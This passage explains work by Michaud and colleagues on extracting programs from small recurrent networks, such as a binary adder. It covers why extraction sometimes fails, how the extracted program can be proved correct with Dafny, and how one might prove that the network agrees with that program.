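Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks, noise put a few hidden states in the wrong cluster, so the transition table was slightly wrong and the search found no formula. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities and had no clusters. The second failure is likely to be common in world models, which have to represent positions and speeds.

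Ordinary verification tools can prove properties of an extracted program. Michaud and colleagues did this by hand for one program, using Dafny to prove that the extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network, because they compared the two only on test data. An unusual input could still push the network's hidden state away from all four clusters.

This gap matters less if engineers follow Tegmark's proposal and deploy the program instead of the network. They then only have to show that the program models the world well enough, as they would for any other world model. If they keep the network, they need a proof that the two agree. This could be manageable for the adder, which has four clusters and four possible pairs of input bits, giving 16 combinations. For each one, a verifier would check whether the network sends the whole region around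 the cluster into the region around the correct next cluster. If all 16 checks succeeded, and the output was correct throughout each region, the network would agree with the program on inputs of any length.
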